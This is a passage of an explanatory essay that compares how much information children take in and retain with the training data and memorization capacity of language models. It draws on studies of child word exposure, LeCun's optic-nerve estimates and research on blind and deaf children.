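The two bits in this formula are what a brain saves each time it encodes the orientation of one edge, once it knows the range of orientations. The kittens learned the range itself, and specifying its centre and width to the nearest degree takes about 15 bits. That is still very little, so the conclusion holds for this experiment.

It is much less clear that this holds for ordinary vision. The researchers restricted only one property of the kittens' surroundings, so the calculation can cover only that property. Zheng and Meister extend the argument to other statistics of natural scenes, such as the mix of coarse and fine detail, which a few bits can also describe. They add that these statistics are about the same everywhere in the visual field, so the brain needs to learn them only once.

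But a person who can see well knows much more than such averages. Scrambling a photograph of a face can preserve its exact mix of coarse and fine detail yet leave nothing that looks like a face. A child has to learn how the parts of a scene go together in order to recognise faces, judge how a cloth will fold or guess what the back of a chair looks like. Applying that knowledge everywhere in the visual field saves the brain from storing it many times, but the child still has to learn it once.

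Language models show that a learner can gain a lot from input without acting on it, since in pretraining they learn from their errors in predicting each token. If the brain learns to see by predicting its own input, errors could arise in predicting any of the signals the optic nerve carries, including those from parts of the scene that the person ignores. Zheng and Meister reply to this kind of suggestion that nobody has convincingly explained how subconscious stimuli could get around the limit. Prediction is a possible explanation, but we don't know how many bits a child's brain would retain this way. Their limit of 4 gigabytes is therefore reasonable for facts and events that people can report, but unproven for perception and skill.

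### What people retain

Other researchers have started from what people know. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the capacity of human memory from people's performance on several tasks. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) summarises his work. In one task, people saw many pictures and later had to tell them from new ones. Landauer supposed that memory gives each picture a random code. If the codes were short, a new picture's code would often match an old one's by chance, and people would mistake the new picture for one they had seen. From their accuracy, he estimated that memory uses 10 to 14 bits per picture. All his methods gave a total of around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

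That is less than 1 bit per second over 70 years of waking life, well within Zheng and Meister's limit. It is also the minimum that would explain the test results. Someone who remembers the expression on a face in a picture has stored more than the 14 bits needed to recognise the picture, and the test doesn't measure the rest.

Mollica and Piantadosi did a similar calculation for language alone. For each kind of knowledge, they estimated a learner's uncertainty before and after learning and took the difference. They assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms.

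| Kind of knowledge | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |

The best guesses add up to about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. Spread over 18 years, that is about 1,900 bits a day. At 10 bits per second, a person would take in that many bits in a little over three minutes.

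Nearly all of the total is word meaning, which is also the hardest part to estimate. Mollica and Piantadosi treat meanings as small regions in a 300-dimensional space, and assume that learning a word gives 1 bit of information about its location in each dimension. They base this on the distances between words in WordNet, a database of word relations. Their formula gives half the reduction in uncertainty that the standard formula for normal distributions gives. Correcting it would roughly double the best guess, which would still be below the high estimate. The low estimate assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with each, which takes log₂(40,000!) bits, or about 554,000.

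Speech sounds are a better test of unconscious learning than the kittens, because infants learn them in ordinary life. Xie and Alanwar describe how six-month-old infants can tell apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish, and mostly lose this ability by twelve months. Their hearing adapts to their language without anyone teaching them. Mollica and Piantadosi put the result of this learning at under 1,500 bits. This supports Zheng and Meister's view that a large change in perception can come from very little information, although a language has only about 50 speech sounds and the visual world has no such short list.

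### What language models retain

Researchers can measure the capacity of a language model more directly. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences of random tokens. The entropy of such data is known exactly, and because the data contains no patterns, a model can lower its loss only by memorising. If a dataset has an entropy of 11 million bits, and a program with access to the trained model can encode it in 4 million, the model must hold the other 7 million.

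As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the amount their models memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model in their table of capacities, with 6.86 million parameters stored at 16 bits each, memorised 25 million bits, twice Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for an adult's knowledge of English. Doubling the storage to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the space in a parameter seems to go unused.

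Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At 3.7 bits of entropy per token, its training text contained about 5.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the model could retain at most about 1 bit in 1,900. A model trained on real text first memorises particular passages. Once it runs out of room, it begins to replace them with patterns that apply to many passages.

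The total for the 8-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation, since that model is over a thousand times larger than the largest one in the table. The number of bits per parameter also varies with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in very small models that had to memorise random labels. Depending on the method, the estimated capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model ranges from 0.8 to 3.6 gigabytes.

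| What the figure describes | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Space needed to list the strengths of all synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | about 50 terabytes |
| A century of input at 10 bits per second | 3 × 10¹⁰ | under 4 gigabytes |
| Capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 3.6 bits each | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.6 gigabytes |
| A lifetime's memory, according to Landauer | 10⁹ | 125 megabytes |
| An adult's knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 1.5 megabytes |

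The second and third rows nearly match by coincidence. One is the most that could enter a person's memory at an assumed rate, and the other is the most that a model could hold. Landauer's figure is more comparable to the model's, and it is about 30 times smaller. That doesn't show that the model knows more than a person, because the two tests differ in how much they can detect. Morris and colleagues can check the probability a model gives every token in its training data, whereas a psychologist sees only people's answers to the experiment's questions.

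The closest human equivalent to memorising random tokens is the contest in memorising binary digits. At the record holder's pace, a person would need about 190 years, without breaks or forgetting, to memorise as many random bits as the 8-billion-parameter model could hold.

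## The words children hear and the data models are trained on

Words are the one input that researchers can count in nearly the same way for a child and for a language model. A child in a very talkative home hears perhaps 60 million words by age five, whereas some developers have disclosed training sets of tens of trillions of words. Both counts are imprecise, because it is hard to record ordinary family life for long enough to get a fair sample, and most leading developers keep the size of their training sets secret.

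### Recording what a child hears

The older method is to visit a family, record an hour of talk and transcribe it by hand. In the best-known study of this kind, which Betty Hart and Todd Risley published in 1995, observers visited 42 American families for an hour a month until the children were three. Transcribing, coding and analysing the 1,300 hours of recordings took another four years.

Transcripts show who said what, but an hour with an observer in the room may not be typical. Parents might talk more when someone is listening, and Hart and Risley usually recorded in the early evening, when families talk a lot anyway. Other researchers recorded 44 infants in both hour-long videos and day-long audio, and counted two to four times as many nouns per minute in the videos.

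Many newer studies use LENA (Language Environment Analysis), a small recorder that a child wears in a pocket all day. Its software sorts the sound into categories such as adult speech, the child's voice, other children, electronic media and noise. It then estimates how many words the adults said from the vowels and consonants it detects in their clear speech, without recognising the words themselves.

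Over 70 hours of recordings, these estimates were on average 2% lower than counts by human transcribers. They are less accurate for short stretches. *Predicting developmental outcomes in middle childhood* reports a correlation of 0.79 between the software's counts and human counts in 64 five-minute excerpts. The software is therefore better for estimating averages than for describing a particular conversation.

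The adult word count includes talk between adults within about ten feet of the child, but can't distinguish it from talk addressed to the child. It excludes television, overlapping speech, and speech from other children. Excluding other children's speech matters most where children spend their days with siblings and cousins. *Beyond adult speech* argues for studying this speech directly, because children may find it more interesting than adult speech, though it may be harder to understand.

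Audio recorders also miss reading and signing. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that deaf people who sign and read take in far less language than hearing people. But it gives no count of signs, and a child whose parents sign all day could plausibly see as much language as other children hear.

### From the first year to age twenty

Between 2006 and 2009, 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area contributed 3,213 usable recordings of 12 hours each. Adults said an average of about 12,700 words a day near the child, or just over 1,000 an hour. At that rate, a child hears 18.5 million words in four years.

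Multiplying the number of words a child hears per day by the child's age gives a reasonable estimate of the total, because the daily number changes little with age. In Denver it was about a fifth higher for babies of two to four months than for older children, and then stayed level up to age four. Back-and-forth exchanges between child and adult did increase, from 200–300 a day in the first year to around 500 by the second birthday.

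Frank also found no significant change with age in four other sets of recordings (*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, 2026). For the average child, Frank uses a higher rate of 1,537 words an hour, based on hand-made transcripts for 42 children. With 12 waking hours a day, this comes to 561,000 words a month, or 20 million by age three.

Frank's rate is almost 50% higher than the Denver rate, even though it includes only speech addressed to the child and the Denver rate also includes overheard talk. Observers probably recorded livelier hours than average, while the 12-hour Denver recordings include naps. The gap between the two rates gives some idea of the uncertainty in any figure for an average child.

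Children also differ a great deal in how many words they hear. Frank gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million a month, and treats 30 to 40 million by age three as a rough ceiling.

The earlier article *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) extends this range to adulthood. At 100,000 words a month, a child hears 6 million words by age five and somewhat under 30 million by twenty. At a million words a month, the totals are 60 million and more than 200 million.

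Reading can add almost as much again. Someone who reads two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, takes in at least another 10 million words a year. After 10 to 15 years of such reading, a twenty-year-old from a talkative home could have heard and read about 400 million words. Few people read that much, since 10 million words a year takes nearly two hours a day at 250 words a minute.

Other estimates fall within these bounds. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) calculates that over 18 years, a child who attends to 600 words an hour for eight hours a day hears 32 million words, and one who attends to 1,800 an hour for twelve hours a day hears 142 million. *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses a figure of 200 million words by adulthood, assuming that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour.

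### Differences between families and cultures

*Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) compares four studies of speech around young children. The table shows the paper's estimates of all the speech a child hears in a year, including speech addressed to others.

| Children studied | Average (million words a year) | Range across families |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking, urban, higher-income (6 families) | 18.2 | 11.2–25.7 |
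| English-speaking, urban, higher-income (13 families) | 11.0 | 5.2–17.9 |
| Dutch-speaking, higher-income (1 child) | 9.3 | |
| Mayan-speaking, rural (6 families) | 4.5 | 3.3–5.8 |
| Spanish-speaking, urban, lower-income (29 families) | 3.3 | 0.5–9.4 |
| English-speaking, urban, lower-income (6 families) | 3.3 | 1.2–5.0 |

The original studies measured different things, so many of these figures rest on assumptions. Some studies counted utterances, which were converted to words for the comparison using an average utterance length. Others counted only speech addressed to the child. According to the paper, the conversions should be taken "with a large grain of salt".

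The child in the quietest home heard about one fiftieth as many words as the child in the most talkative home. Part of that difference may be chance, since the figures for the Spanish-speaking families come from day-long recordings at 19 months, and a single day doesn't reliably show how much a family usually talks. When some of the Denver families recorded two days in a row, the adult word counts from the two days correlated at 0.66. For recordings a month or more apart, the correlation was only about 0.4.

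Researchers disagree most about how exposure varies with income. In Hart and Risley's study, parents in professional families addressed 2,153 words an hour to their children, and parents in the welfare group, which had only six families, addressed 616. Multiplying the difference by 14 hours a day for four years gives 31 million words, which became famous as the "30-million-word gap".

The Denver recordings suggest a much smaller gap. Children whose mothers had finished college heard about 3,000 more words a day than children whose mothers had not, which adds up to roughly 4 million by age four. A gap of 30 million appeared only between the most and least talkative 2% of families. College graduates are a broader group than Hart and Risley's professionals, so some of the difference between the two results comes from comparing different groups.

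In *Language Does Matter*, Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2018) defend their earlier count of the words that families spoke in five communities. In low-income African American homes in the Black Belt, a region of the American South, the main caregivers addressed 1,838 words an hour to their children, nearly as many as the professionals in Hart and Risley's study. Sperry and colleagues found that the gap disappeared once they included speech from the rest of the family and talk that the child overheard. Their samples did not include professional families, so the comparison with that group relies on Hart and Risley's numbers.

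Roberta Golinkoff and four other researchers, who had criticised the original study, argue in their commentary *Language Matters* (2018) that children learn mainly from good-quality speech directed to them, so adding overheard speech does not remove the problem. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Evidence about income from larger samples is mixed. In *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 40,000 hours of recordings from 12 countries and found that a mother's education did not explain how much adult talk her child heard. They measured how often adults near the child spoke, whether or not to the child.

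The distinction between directed and overheard speech matters even more when comparing cultures. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* reports that children in every group it compared heard more speech between adults than speech addressed to them. It also cites an almost tenfold difference in the share of child-directed speech between children in Chicago and Yucatec Mayan children in Mexico before age three. The Dutch child in the table heard 9.3 million words a year, 1.4 million of them directed to the child.

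A comparison with language models should probably include overheard speech, because a model's training text isn't addressed to the model either. If children learn only from speech directed to them, the child's total is smaller by a further factor of roughly two to seven, based on the groups in the table.

### Text for training language models

Frank's 2023 article lists 500 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), a trillion for Google DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022), and a leaked figure of 3.6 trillion for an unnamed company's model. Training sets have grown since then. Meta trained Llama 3.1 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens. In 2025, Alibaba reported training Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, about 80 times the figure for GPT-3.

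Developers of the strongest models rarely disclose comparable numbers, so estimates for 2026 vary widely. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, estimate that many current models are trained on 1 to 10 trillion words. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for frontier models, but does not explain how it was estimated.

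Training compute puts a rough limit on how many tokens a model could have processed. McCandlish gave 10²⁶ FLOP as a ceiling for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Within that ceiling, a model with a trillion active parameters could have processed at most 17 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion at most 170 trillion. Anthropic does not disclose its parameter counts, but only models with fairly few active parameters could have processed hundreds of trillions of tokens.

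Disclosed totals also include data unlike the speech children hear. Qwen 3's training data covers 119 languages and dialects, far more than any child hears, and includes computer code, which has no close equivalent in a child's surroundings. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion training tokens include images and video as well as text, so counting them all as text overstates how much language the model received.

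Databases of training sets and counts of children's words also treat repetition differently. Our World in Data defines the size of a training set as the number of distinct examples, so a page used five times in training counts only once. A count based on a recorder in a child's pocket includes every word of a bedtime story each time a parent reads it aloud. Counting repeated passages only once would lower the child's total, perhaps by a lot, but nobody seems to have measured this for a whole childhood.

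### How large 15 trillion tokens is

The training set for Llama 3.1 contains 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. It would take up about 63 terabytes at 4.2 bytes per token, the ratio in the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 86,000 years to finish it, or 128,000 years with eight hours of sleep a night.

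By comparison, the 400 million words that a keen reader might take in by age twenty would fit in a text file of about 2.4 gigabytes, less than one part in 25,000 of the training set.

The number of tokens per word depends on the text. Frank's 2026 study used 24 million words of English transcripts from CHILDES, an archive of conversations with children. Software split these into about 47 million tokens, or roughly two per word, compared with 1.4 in the 2020 web text. This variation alone could easily make estimates of a training set's word count wrong by half.

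### Images, sound and video

Training sets in other media also exceed a child's experience, but by a much smaller factor than text training sets do. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, on about a million hours of video. A four-year-old has been awake for around 16,000 hours, so the model received about 60 times as many hours of moving images as the child.

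The ratio is similar for recorded speech. OpenAI trained the first version of its speech-recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio. If a spoken word lasts 0.4 seconds, as *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* assumes, Frank's average child hears about 62 hours of actual speech a month. Over twenty years this adds up to 15,000 hours, about one forty-fifth of Whisper's training data.

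LAION-5B, a public collection released in 2022, lists 5.85 billion captioned still images on the web. Satellite and radar archives contain many more images that no child would ever see, and developers of self-driving cars collect their own recordings. *The data black hole at the center of AI* also mentions millions of hours of demonstrations for training robots.

A developer can count the files it used to train a model, but researchers have no comparable record of what an individual child hears, so any total for a whole childhood is an extrapolation. Feng and Frank used BabyView, a collection of recordings from the point of view of young children at home. After filtering, the English transcripts from all the families contained 4.67 million words. Frank estimates that an average child hears that many in a little over eight months.

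### Text that models write for training

Some training text comes from other models. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write textbooks, exercises and code for Qwen 3. Developers count such synthetic text in the token total along with human-written text. It may add little new information, since a model that writes a textbook largely rearranges what it learned from its own training data. Synthetic text can still help, for example by explaining a rare subject many times in different words.

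Researchers also use synthetic text to imitate a child's input. TinyDialogues is a collection of computer-generated conversations written as if for children of particular ages. Feng and Frank trained models on up to 12.8 million words of it, nearly three times as much as they could get from BabyView.

The usual totals of training data don't include the text a model writes during reinforcement learning. During this stage, the model tries to solve a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes a common method, GRPO, in which a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice.

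If a developer trained a model on a million tasks, with 1,000 attempts at each and an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would write 10 trillion tokens, two thirds as many as in Llama 3.1's whole training set. These numbers are illustrative, because leading developers don't publish the real ones. Unlike ordinary training text, the attempts bring in no outside information except their grades. A grade of right or wrong carries at most 1 bit, however long the attempt.

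People also supply part of the material for this stage. According to the essay, each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample solutions and grading instructions and explain their reasoning. One of its examples is specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files. The experts' work adds far fewer tokens than a web archive, but it is much more specific to the task.

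Children also practise speaking. Two- to three-year-olds in the Denver recordings made about 2,300 speech-like sounds a day, or 840,000 a year, and adults responded to many of them. Frank's 2026 study included children's own utterances in the training data for its language models because children hear themselves speak. Adult word counts from day-long recorders exclude this speech, much as a model's token total excludes its own attempts.

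### The ratio in words

The table gives the ratio of words in three disclosed training sets to words a person has heard or read, counting each token as three quarters of a word. The rows for average children use Frank's figure of 561,000 words a month and leave out reading.

| Person | Words so far | Llama 3.1 (11 trillion words) | Qwen 3 (27 trillion words) | Llama 4 Scout (up to 30 trillion words) |
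|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 1,900,000 | 4,500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Average three-year-old | 20 million | 560,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Average twelve-year-old | 81 million | 140,000 | 330,000 | 370,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a great deal | 400 million | 28,000 | 68,000 | 75,000 |

A model is trained on about 100,000 to 1.5 million times as many words as an average child has heard, depending on the child's age and the training set. The ratio falls below 100,000 only for the adult reader. The twelve-year-old's 81 million words is close to the upper limit of 100 million in the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears.

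The dispute over the word gap makes little difference to the comparison between children and models. Hart and Risley's professional families spoke 3.5 times as many words to their children as the families on welfare did, so the ratio of a model's training words to a child's words differs by the same factor between the two groups. Even the child who heard the most words in any of these studies heard a tiny fraction of the words a model is trained on.

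*The data black hole at the center of AI* describes the gap as close to a millionfold, comparing 200 million words by adulthood with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Those figures give a ratio of 50,000 for a training set of 10 trillion tokens, and reach a million only at 200 trillion. The paper also counts each token as a word, which overstates the ratio by about a third. A millionfold gap is a fair description for a toddler, but too high for an adult unless frontier training sets are several times larger than any of the three in the table.

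The ratio has also grown quickly because training sets have expanded. GPT-3's 500 billion tokens were only about 900 times what the same keen twenty-year-old has read and heard.

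## Whether a child receives more data than a language model

Language models receive tens of thousands to millions of times as many words as people do. LeCun gets nearly the opposite result by comparing a model's text with all the data that passes along a child's optic nerves. He uses this comparison to argue that text alone cannot lead to human-level AI. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years and now chairs AMI Labs, which trains models on video and sensor data.

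### Two versions of the calculation

In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, took a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and allowed 2 bytes for each, which gives 20 terabytes. For the child, LeCun multiplied 16,000 waking hours by 2 million optic nerve fibres (a million for each eye) and 10 bytes per second per fibre:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

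By these numbers, a four-year-old has received 1,100 terabytes, about 50 times as much as the model, and had already received more than the model after 300 hours awake. LeCun gave the same totals in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) and concluded that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world.

The numbers were different a year and a half after the 2024 lecture. The table compares that lecture with LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, and LeCun (2026), in *World Models*. The 2025 and 2026 numbers agree.

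| | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total for the model | 20 terabytes | 90 terabytes |
| Bytes per second per nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Total for the child | 1,100 terabytes | 110 terabytes |
| Child's total ÷ model's total | 55 | 1.2 |

The child's lead shrank by a factor of about 45. Larger training sets and the extra byte per token account for a factor of 4.5, and the lower rate per fibre accounts for a factor of 10. The later slides contain no explanation of the change and still include the claim that the child has seen more data than the model. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun described the two amounts as about the same at a 2026 summit in Paris. He now mainly contrasts the time involved, since a person reading nine hours a day would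 need 400,000 years to read the text.

The newer rate for the nerve, one byte per second per fibre, is much better supported than the older rate of ten. One byte is 8 bits, close to the average of about 9 bits per second that Koch and colleagues found in guinea pigs. Ten bytes is 80 bits, which is near the upper estimate for a fibre that fires 50 times a second, and few fibres fire that fast for long.

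The change from 2 to 3 bytes per token is also reasonable, because two bytes can represent at most 65,536 tokens and many recent models have larger vocabularies. But it is a choice about file formats, and the totals are close enough that such choices can change which is larger.

### The comparison at age four

A more careful estimate can be made from the measured rates. One human eye sends an estimated 8.75 million bits per second. Because the two eyes' views overlap, 12 million bits per second is a reasonable figure for the pair, which comes to 86 terabytes over 16,000 hours.

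Llama 4 Scout's training set contained 40 trillion tokens, some of them images and video. If all of them are treated as text, whether the model receives more data than the child depends on how many bytes are used to store each token, even though the text is the same. At 2 bytes per token, the training set takes up 80 terabytes, and the child receives 8% more. At LeCun's 3 bytes, it takes up 120 terabytes, which is more than the child receives. Stored as ordinary characters, at about 4.2 bytes per token, it takes up 168 terabytes, nearly twice the child's total.

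Entropy measures the information that a good predictor could not have guessed, and it doesn't depend on the file format. At about 4 bits per token, the 40 trillion tokens contain 20 terabytes of such information, and the child has received about four times as much. If human nerve fibres each carry 6 to 13 bits per second, the range for guinea pigs, the child has received between 43 and 187 terabytes, or roughly two to nine times the entropy of the text.

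At 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for human behaviour, the same child has taken in 72 megabytes. The text is nearly 300,000 times larger.

| Where the child's input is measured | Total by age four | Compared with 20 terabytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| Cones of both eyes, at capacity | 23,000 terabytes | 1,200 times more |
| Both optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 rate | 1,100 terabytes | 55 times more |
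| Both optic nerves, scaled from guinea pigs | 86 terabytes | 4 times more |
| Behaviour, at 10 bits per second | 72 megabytes | 280,000 times less |
| Words heard, at 1 bit per character | 20 megabytes | 1 million times less |

The last row uses Frank's average of 561,000 words a month. The child's total falls by a factor of about a billion from the top row to the bottom, though every row describes the same child over the same four years. No plausible correction to the number of fibres or waking hours would change the total by nearly that much, so whether the child receives more data than a language model depends on where the child's data is measured.

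Others who have tried the calculation ran into the same problem. The online post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* counts data at the receptors. It multiplies 130 million light receptors by 10 signals a second, adds smaller amounts for the other senses, and gets 159 petabytes (159,000 terabytes) by age thirty. At 5 bytes per token, that would be about 32,000 trillion tokens. Readers objected that the optic nerve carries about a thousandth of what the receptors take in, which cuts the total to 32 trillion tokens, fewer than Llama 4 Scout was trained on. The author then recalculated with 10 million bits per second for vision alone and got 157 trillion tokens.

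*On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a 2023 blog post, avoids some of the uncertainty by calculating how many bits per second a three-year-old would need to have received to match Llama 65B, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per token and 12 waking hours a day, the child would need 474,000 bits per second. The eyes probably supply over 20 times that. To match 40 trillion tokens by age four, a child would need 11 million bits per second, which is almost exactly what the eyes are thought to send. The claim that children receive more data was therefore safer in 2023 than it is now, because training sets have grown.

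### Predictable input

The 4 bits per token of text are only the information that a language model cannot predict from thousands of preceding characters and its earlier training on trillions of words. Nobody has subtracted predictable information from the child's 86 terabytes in a comparable way. The rate that Koch and colleagues measured excludes only what was predictable within a few dozen milliseconds.

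To measure visual input the way they measure text, researchers would need a predictor trained on everything the child had experienced so far, which could estimate the probability of each new signal in the optic nerve. It would predict well for much of the day, since a child who turns back towards the kitchen table, for example, sees almost the same thing as ten seconds earlier. Movement, new places and fine detail would be harder to predict.

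No such predictor exists, but we can work out how good it would have to be. If it could predict more than 77% of the information in the nerves, less than 20 terabytes would remain, and the language model's text would be the larger amount. Work on video suggests that this is possible. IEEE Spectrum describes a system from Meta that learns from video by filling in hidden parts of the picture. The researchers could hide up to 95% of each frame because successive frames are so alike. If 95% of what the optic nerves carry were also predictable, only about 4 terabytes would remain.

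That is a rough guide at best. The retina removes some of the redundancy that a camera records, so less of its output is predictable. Meta's system also didn't have to restore every hidden pixel exactly, whereas an entropy calculation counts every error. Still, the child's fourfold lead is small compared with the redundancy in ordinary video, so I am not confident that the child would still be ahead after removing it.

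 The lead may well disappear once someone can do the calculation properly.

### Redundancy as material for learning

According to *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text but regards this as an advantage, because self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a training program hides part of the data and the model predicts it from the rest, which LeCun (2022) calls learning to fill in the blanks. This works only if the parts are related, which they are not in white noise. For example, in video, a ball that rolls behind a sofa usually comes out at the other side, and a learner that predicts this has learned something about objects.

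Barlow proposed in 1959 that the retina strips out redundancy, but his later paper *Redundancy reduction revisited* argues that hidden redundancy can be an important source of knowledge about the environment, and that ignoring it can lead to catastrophic errors in judging what is likely. For example, an animal that treats two warning signs as independent when one always accompanies the other will be far too sure of its conclusion.

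So the comparison shouldn't simply exclude the predictable part of the child's input. But once a learner can predict a regularity correctly, there is no error left to learn from. One reader of the post about the 30-year-old observed that looking at a bedroom wall again adds almost nothing to one's understanding of the world, although LeCun's total counts every look in full.

Text is redundant as well. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* points out that people keep writing about the same few subjects, such as politics, food and sport, and that this repetition may help a model learn what matters. Redundancy therefore gives video an advantage only if video contains regularities that text lacks, which LeCun thinks it does. When Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed and might contain enough to build a model of the physical world, LeCun replied that language is only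 an approximate representation of what people perceive and imagine. In his view, much of what people do with their hands relies on mental models that they never put into words.

That may be right, but it is a claim about the content of the data, and the number of terabytes does little to support it. In his research, LeCun treats much of the visual stream as useless for learning. In the interview with Fridman, he gives the example of a camera panning across a room. A model might predict that more wall will appear, but it cannot predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the solution LeCun favours, in which a model learns a simplified description of the scene and predicts only what is in that description. The model drops the details it cannot predict, all of which are included in the 86 terabytes.

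A child may learn only a little information from a large amount of sensory data. LeCun tells Manyika that most six-month-olds haven't worked out that unsupported objects fall, and that ten-month-olds have. In between, babies in high chairs repeatedly throw their toys on the floor and watch them drop. Each throw sends millions of bits along the optic nerves, but nearly all of them concern details such as the colour of the toy and the pattern of the floor, while whether the toy falls is about one bit of information.

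### People who are born blind

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that sensory data can't be what makes humans smart, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes similarly argues that people born blind and deafblind people are not at a severe disadvantage, except in tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. He suggests that anyone who plots human data against AI data should put blind people on the same chart.

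Neither Patel nor Byrnes cites studies, and their numbers are rough. Patel puts a person's sensory input at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, without showing the calculation. Counting optic nerve data at 2 bytes per token gives 43 trillion tokens by age four. Byrnes says from memory that over 99% of sensory data is visual, and adds that the method of counting is controversial. If each ear sends 800,000 bits per second and touch sends 900,000, both very rough estimates, vision supplies only about five sixths of the total.

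Research on blind people mostly supports the argument. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed the development of a blind girl named Kelli, who learned to use even words such as "look" and "see" sensibly. When an experimenter told sighted children in blindfolds to look up, they tilted their heads back, but Kelli raised her hands, because for her looking meant exploring by touch.

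In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people who had been blind from birth to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind participants largely agreed with sighted people on every property except colour. Colour was also the property that sighted people found easiest to put into words, which is evidence against the idea that blind people memorise what sighted people tell them. Their answers suggested that they instead reasoned from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, someone who knows that a creature is a bird can infer that it has feathers without being told.

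Blindness does delay some early development. Selma Fraiberg studied ten infants who were blind from birth (*Insights from the Blind*, 1977). They sat and stood at close to the usual ages, but they were months late in reaching for objects, crawling and walking. A sighted baby can see a toy across the room and head towards it, while a blind baby first has to discover that a sound comes from something it could touch. Vision evidently speeds up learning about space, though other senses can later make up much of the difference.

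Byrnes's claim is much better supported for blindness alone than for deafblindness. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Deafblindness from birth is rare, and its causes often damage the brain as well, so it is difficult to compare intelligence fairly.

One reply to the whole argument is that a blind child still learns from more than words, because hearing and touch convey many of the same facts about the world as sight. A blind baby who drops a spoon hears it land and can feel for it on the floor. The child can also feel edges, weight, solidity and the layout of a room. Blindness removes most of a child's data, but at the rates above, hearing and touch would still bring in about 18 terabytes by age four, nearly as much as the entropy of the model's text.

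Touch does not fully substitute for sight, at least at first. In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011), Richard Held and colleagues tested young people in India who had been blind from birth and gained sight through surgery. At first they could not pick out by sight an object they had just felt, but the ability developed rapidly. What they had learned by touch may have helped them learn to see.

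The evidence from blindness therefore weakens the comparison of data quantities more than LeCun's conclusion. LeCun says that intelligence needs grounding in some environment, possibly a simulated one, and blind people have that. But if losing five sixths of the data makes so little difference to a person's reasoning, we can infer very little from the ratio of a child's data to a model's, whether it is 50 or 1, about which of them can reason better.

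### Deaf children who grow up without a language

Language supplies far less data than vision. By the table's count, the words an average child hears by age four contain about 20 megabytes, roughly a four-millionth of what the optic nerves carry in that time. Even so, a child deprived of those words can suffer lasting harm.

Over nine in ten deaf children in the United States have hearing parents, most of whom don't know a sign language when the child is born. If the child can't hear speech well enough to learn it, and nobody signs, the child may reach school age with hardly any language, which researchers call language deprivation. Deaf children whose parents sign learn to sign on much the same schedule as hearing children learn to speak, so deafness itself is not the cause.

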